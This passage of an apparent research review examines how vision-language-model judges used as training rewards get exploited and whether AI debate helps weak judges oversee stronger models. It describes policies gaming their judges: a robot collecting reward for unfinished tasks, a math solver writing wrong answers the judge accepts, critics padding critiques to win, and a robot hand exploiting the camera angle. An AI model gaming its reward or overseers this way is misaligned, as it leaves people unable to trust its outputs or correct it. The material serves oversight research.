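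The detector's score depends only on the most convincing person in each frame, so a badly deformed bystander need not lower it. People rating human appearance would probably notice the bystander, but the reward does not train the generator to correct the deformity.

### Robots rewarded for unfinished tasks

In simulation, researchers can compare a visual reward with what happened. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, using a reward from a VLM that took video and the task instruction as input and output success or failure. Across five training runs, the reward rose, but the robot never completed the task. The VLM often labeled the task a success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object.

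To reduce these false alarms, the researchers changed the VLM's instruction before training the robot. They gave the VLM clips from a few expert demonstrations and had a second model rewrite the instruction up to 100 times, keeping each rewrite that improved the verdicts. Avoiding false alarms counted 100 times as much as recognising true successes. The search could therefore get stuck on instructions that made the VLM reject everything, so the researchers ran it several times from different starting points.

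On a can-placing task, the judge given the original instruction recognised every completed attempt but also approved 26.1% of unfinished ones. With the new instruction, it approved no unfinished attempts but recognised only 68.8% of completed ones. Robots trained with the new instruction succeeded more often.

Rad and colleagues' measure, the chance of accepting a right answer minus the chance of accepting a wrong one, would have been higher for the original instruction, at 0.74 against 0.69. Their model assumes random errors, but these errors were predictable. A missed success only slows learning, whereas a policy can learn to pick up a can before it learns to place it, and so can collect false rewards long before any real ones.

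Some of the new instructions described the scene incorrectly. One called a blue stick red, apparently because the VLM perceived it that way, so the wording fit the VLM's error without correcting it.

The method also worked on a physical robot learning to put a lid on a pot. After around 100 attempts, the robot's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction, and similar to that of a robot trained with a hand-written test for success.

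Expert demonstrations contain unfinished attempts but few other kinds of failure. So a judge using an instruction tuned on them may still approve a robot that does the wrong thing, like the robot that opened the wrong drawer in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

### Physics animations that people also judged to be better

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, found no sign that training on VLM verdicts had led to reward hacking. They trained text-only language models to write code for animations, such as a charged particle spiralling up the inside of a dome. A program ran the code and recorded a video. Three VLMs then answered 4 to 12 yes-or-no questions about the video, such as whether the particle slows down as it rises, and a majority vote decided the result. The language model received a reward only if every answer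 was yes.

A fourth VLM that was not used in this training judged the finished policies, and people checked its verdicts. The table gives percentages for a 7-billion-parameter policy.

| Stage | Passed by the judge | Passed by people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| After learning from examples | 4.4 | 6.1 | 88.2 |
| After reward training | 11.1 | 15.8 | 88.7 |

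There is good evidence that reward training really improved the animations. People's pass rate more than doubled during training, and the judge passed fewer animations than people did. If the policy had learned to fool the judge, the judge should have passed more than people did.

The agreement figures look high partly because most animations failed. A judge that rejected everything would have agreed with people on about 84% of the final outputs. The figures also seem to cover only some of the outputs, because with pass rates of 4.4% and 6.1%, agreement over all outputs would be at least 89.5%, and the table gives 88.2%. If the comparison left out code that produced no playable video, a judge that rejected everything would still have agreed with people on about 81% of the rest.

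A larger policy, with 32 billion parameters, provides a better test. After reward training, the judge passed at least 35.9% of the policy's animations and agreed with people 86.9% of the time. If both figures cover the same outputs, people must have passed at least 23%, so a judge that rejected everything could have agreed with them at most 77% of the time.

The same judge agreed with people on 87.8% of 2,136 videos from another model, DeepSeek-R1, about as often as two annotators had agreed with each other. People passed 36% of these videos. When the judge read only the code, agreement fell to 69.1%. It wrongly rejected 499 good animations and wrongly passed 162 bad ones, although Wang and colleagues warn that a judge without the video can be too optimistic about code.

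The judge with the video still made exploitable mistakes. In 19% of its disagreements with people, it reported seeing an important movement that had happened outside the frame. Reward training lasted only 150 steps, and a policy trained for longer might learn to move difficult events out of view, much as the robot hand in 2017 used the camera angle.

The reward was probably harder to exploit because it was based on several specific questions rather than a single overall score. But the questions cover only what the description requires, so an animation could contain an extra object and still pass. The researchers didn't compare three voting judges with one or test the effect of the number of questions, so their results can't show which safeguard mattered, or whether the policy would have exploited a simpler reward.

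### Measuring quality independently of the reward

The studies differ in how they checked whether higher rewards meant better outputs.

| Study | Training reward | Main check on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | VLM, with or without written facts | Text-only GPT-4 |
| Yao and colleagues | Word matching, or a VLM for charts | Larger VLM, also the checker for charts |
| Xu | Known answers, with or without a shuffling penalty | Known answers and the same shuffling |
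| Lian and colleagues | VLM trained on human labels | Automatic scores |
| Ashutosh and colleagues | Human detector and phase descriptions | People |
| *From Demonstrations to Rewards* | VLM | Simulator's record of success |
| Wang and colleagues | Three VLMs | A fourth VLM and people |

Only the robot experiment directly shows reward rising without any real success, because the simulator recorded every outcome without relying on anyone's perception. In the studies by Ashutosh et al. and Wang et al., people confirmed that rewards from imperfect visual models had improved the outputs. Xu could measure accuracy independently, but not whether the model was using the video. The other three studies relied on models or automatic scores to evaluate the outputs, and these may share the reward's mistakes.

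People can also miss a flaw that the reward misses, and realistic video gives them far more to miss than a simple animation does.

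## Debate before a judge who cannot see the image

An overseer who would miss a flaw alone might catch it with help from another AI system. Research on *scalable oversight* looks for ways to check the outputs of systems that know or perceive more than their overseers do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed one such method in *AI safety via debate*. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue before a judge, who decides which is right. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues left the question of where this holds to experiments.

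Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert, the consultant. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. They meant this as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a system learns to sound truthful to people who can't tell whether it is. Debate can beat this form of consultancy fairly easily, because half of the consultant's advice is deliberately wrong.

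To test debate, researchers need debaters that are better informed than the judge. In 2018, AI systems were still worse than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge couldn't see. An image is convenient for this because researchers can control exactly how much of it the judge sees and still know the right answer.

A judge who cannot see the image is a good model of an overseer who never received the decisive evidence, but a poorer model of one who has the image and misreads or ignores it. The second kind of overseer may already have a wrong impression of the image, which an honest debater would have to overcome.

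### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from six random pixels of the pen stroke. It was right 59.4% of the time. The debate then worked as follows:

1. Both debaters receive the whole image. One claims the true digit and the other a false one.
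2. They take turns revealing pixels of the pen stroke, three each.
3. The judge scores the digits using only those six pixels, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins.

The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the judge was 48.2% accurate on random pixels, and the honest debater won 85.2% of the time.

The judge had to compare only two digits instead of ten, but the honest debater got credit for an image only if it beat all nine possible lies. Irving and colleagues also tried a version in which the liar didn't have to commit to a digit. The judge chose among all ten digits, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. The honest debater still won 74.4% of the time with six pixels. This result is the most comparable to the 59.4% for random pixels, and it is a clear gain given that the liar chose half of the pixels.

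The debaters chose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them. A liar claiming that a 4 was a 9 could show the parts that fit both digits, but not add the stroke that would complete the 9. Irving and colleagues consider this restriction essential, noting that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5, for example, was easy to pass off as an 8. An honest debater could have disproved that claim by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels from the pen stroke.

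A search program, rather than a trained model, chose each debater's moves. Before each move, it explored 10,000 continuations and used the judge to evaluate them. The result therefore approximates ideal play against a fixed judge, and doesn't show whether training would produce debaters that play this way. The debaters also had no language, so they couldn't win by sounding confident or arguing at length.

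Irving and colleagues tried a version with language, in which people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal only one pixel. In their example, the honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and the liar answers that it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and revealing it settles the debate. One pixel is enough because a debater who could disprove a claim by revealing a pixel, but doesn't, has effectively conceded the claim. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they did not run a formal experiment.

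### Image questions before a judge who could see

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) included image questions in a larger study of debate. They used MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text and images, and reduced each question to two answer choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as debater, consultant and judge.

The judge received the image and the question, so it had the same evidence and abilities as the debaters. The experiment therefore tests whether arguments help a judge use an image, not whether they can replace it.

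The judge was less accurate after consultancy than after debate. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy significantly worse, but in an appendix they describe the difference from debate as less certain here than on their other kinds of task. Debate did not differ significantly from letting the judge answer directly (p = 0.11). Debate may therefore do better than consultancy mostly because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes the judge less accurate.

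The study also included cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have chosen. On the image questions, that answer was correct 71% of the time. The judge's overall accuracy in these cases was about the same in debate and consultancy. Across the whole study, however, when a second debater opposed a choice, judges were better at rejecting it if it was wrong and somewhat worse at accepting it if it was right.

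### A text-only judge between two vision models

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, withheld the image from the judge. Their debaters were four open vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each, and their judge was a text-only model with 32 billion. The questions came from MMMU, from MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images, and from MME, a set of yes-or-no questions.

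Two models debated a question only if they had answered it differently. Each defended its own answer and wrote a description of the image. After two rounds, the judge rated the debaters' claims for relevance, plausibility and detail, then checked the highest-rated claims against the description written by the debater who made them.

The table shows accuracy on the questions where each model disagreed with another. The last two columns give the accuracy of the judge's verdicts.

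| Model | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |

Molmo-O gained 28.6 points, but it was the weakest of the four models, so the judge could gain a lot just by siding with its opponents. The gain doesn't mean that Molmo-O got better at reading images. Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest model, is a harder test. Debate gave 60.5%, compared with 55.0% for always trusting Qwen2.5-VL, but it beat consultancy by only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

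Consultancy was a fairer comparison here than in the earlier studies because the consultants argued for answers they had chosen themselves. Even so, every consultant except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge much more often than it was right. In debate, a model's win rate was much closer to its accuracy.

The judge could not see the image, but it had more than four times as many parameters as each debater, and its training had focused on reasoning. If a debater described a chart correctly and then made an arithmetic mistake, the judge might have found the right answer by itself. Some of the gain may therefore come from the judge's reasoning rather than the debate. Testing a judge that read both descriptions but none of the arguments would help separate these two effects.

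The judge's evidence also differed from the digit game's pixels in that nobody had verified the descriptions. If one debater describes a park bench with a name carved into it and the other describes the same bench without a name, the judge can check whether each argument fits that debater's own description, but not which description fits the photograph. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description could mislead the judge and suggest giving the judge partial access to the image.

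They also trained two vision-language models on the judge's explanations and tested the models on a dataset left out of the training.

| Model | Before training | Trained on consultancy | Trained on debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.3 | 43.4 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 63.2 | 65.0 | 67.5 |

Consultancy produced about twice as many examples as debate, so the quantity of data doesn't explain debate's advantage. But a larger reasoning model wrote all of the explanations, and the smaller models may have learned its way of reasoning more than anything about images. LLaVA-1.5 improved most on MathVista, by 10.7 points, which would fit this possibility. The models learned only to imitate explanations, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do if they were rewarded according to a blind judge's verdict.

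### Debate as a reward signal

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weak judge label a stronger model's answers accurately enough to use the labels as rewards. The experiments used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. The judge received the whole problem and a proposed answer. In debate, a critic then agreed or disagreed with the answer. In consultancy, the system that had proposed the answer defended it unopposed.

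Debate improved the labels in three of five pairings of debater and judge. The gain was 7 to 16 points in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers. These judges also approved fewer wrong answers, which matters most for training. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message.

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of correct verdicts without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish these conditions firmly.

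A critic that can see the image would easily be better than a blind judge at recognising a false caption. But the judge could only check whether the critic's claims about the image were consistent and plausible, and a false claim can be both.

Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on the labels. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker, frozen model as the judge. The solver's reward was r, the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r.

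Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy eventually fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when training used the known answers.

Debate also created a new way to exploit the judge. In early runs, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words. Such a limit would protect a blind judge less, since a false claim about a picture can be very short. A judge of mathematics can also rework the step the critic attacks, so the result may not carry over to images that the judge can't inspect.

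Arguments alone can sometimes help people judge a claim. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had non-experts judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards, while consultancy did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. People can use general knowledge to test a claim about technology, but they can't use it to determine whether the laptop in a particular photograph is black or silver.

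### Errors that both debaters share

If both debaters mistake a black laptop for a silver one, they have nothing to debate. Adhikari and Lapata's figures allow a rough estimate of how common such shared errors are. On MME, their four models were wrong on 24.8% of questions on average, and two models disagreed on about 28.5%. If every answer was a yes or a no, exactly one model was wrong in each disagreement. The share of questions that both models in a pair got wrong was therefore about

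(2 × 24.8 − 28.5) / 2 ≈ 10.6%.

If the models' errors had been independent, they would have coincided on only about 6% of questions. About 43% of a typical model's mistakes were also made by its opponent and never reached the judge.

Other studies found shared errors. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Before Agreeing*, asked three different vision-language models questions about images. All three agreed on 192 questions, and 34 of those answers were wrong. In an example from *DREAM* (2026), models discussing a photograph of a building described pink flowers and a bumblebee that weren't there, and agreed on a wrong answer. Discussion didn't correct the error, but the models answered correctly when they received the image at twice the resolution.

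Stronger debaters may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same developer or are both highly accurate. Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. That makes the ten worth about as much as

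10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent judges.

Researchers can force a disagreement by assigning each debater a side. But a debater that misreads the laptop will have trouble finding the evidence for "black", even if it is assigned that side.

Debate is more promising for training a policy not to invent details than for training it not to misread images. If the policy adds a detail because the judge tends to reward details, a critic that perceives the image equally well can see that the detail is false and object. But if the policy misreads the image, a critic that is a copy of it will probably misread the image too.

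### What could take the place of the pixel

Debates about text already use evidence that debaters can select but not alter. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human debaters argued about a story that the judge had not read, and software marked which of their quotations were verbatim. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used a similar check. They take earlier results on the same kind of story to suggest that verified quotations helped judges more than the arguments did.

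For an image, the equivalent could be a crop that software cuts from the original file. The judge would need some vision to use it, but perhaps much less than to check the whole picture. Wang, Chang and colleagues had their models mark the regions that supported their answers and compare those regions. Removing the marks lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks from 80.7% to 77.5%. But models can mark the same region and still misread it. When all three models in the first test agreed on both the answer and the region, they were still wrong on 15 of 107 questions.

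A judge must also connect the crop to the right claim. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) proposes a test for this. Evidence should make the answer it supports more likely, and if the evidence changes to support another answer, that answer should become more likely instead. The paper's experiments show that a model can be accurate without using the evidence this way.

Genuine evidence can also mislead. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a selector that shows parts of an image to a classifier, which has to tell boats from islands. Both kinds of picture contain sea and sky. If the two systems train together, they can develop a code in which sea means "boat" and sky means "island". The classifier is then accurate, even though the evidence it receives doesn't distinguish boats from islands. Wäldchen and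 colleagues add an opponent that can also choose what to show, such as the sky from a picture of a boat. To avoid being fooled, the classifier has to answer "don't know" when it sees only sea or sky, so the helpful selector must show a part of the image that identifies the object.

It is harder to prove with a crop that an object is absent than that it is present, as the digit game showed. One solution would be to require whoever claims an object is present to point to it. If a caption mentions a bench, its defender would have to provide a crop showing the bench.

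Counting could work in a similar way. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some limit. One debater gives a total for each half of the range, and the other picks the half whose total is wrong. They keep dividing until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. If two systems disagreed about whether a photograph showed eleven cars, they could divide it until they disagreed only about whether one crop contained a car. The judge would not have to count all the cars, but the debaters would need a rule for cars that cross a dividing line.

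In a video, debaters could cite timestamps, and software could supply the frames. To decide which of two events came first, the judge would only have to recognise each event and compare the times. This would help vision-language models, which are weak at judging order. Debaters could also search a long collection for the deciding moment, the step where most of the mistakes in Islam and Song's benchmark arose. They would need access to every frame, since a fixed sample might miss a brief action. An opponent should be able to show other moments, because an event may happen more than once.

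For audio, software could play the disputed seconds or measure their pitch, loudness and pauses. Even a text-only judge could use a measurement such as a 1.4-second pause, but would still have to decide whether the pause meant hesitation or sarcasm. A model could supply an emotion label, but such labels can be wrong, and most of the audio judges that Park, Chan and colleagues tested followed a wrong one. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) has the same weakness with images because it replaces pixels with concepts that a separate model extracts. Selectors can choose among the concepts but can't alter them, so the evidence is only as reliable as the extraction.

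These ideas for video and audio are extrapolations from work on text and still images. Wang, Chang and colleagues leave video and evidence about timing to future research.

Verified evidence also can't show what a recording didn't capture. Every pixel in the video of the 2017 robot hand was genuine, and any crop would have shown a hand that seemed to be holding the object. An honest debater would have needed a second camera or a measurement of the distance between the hand and the object.
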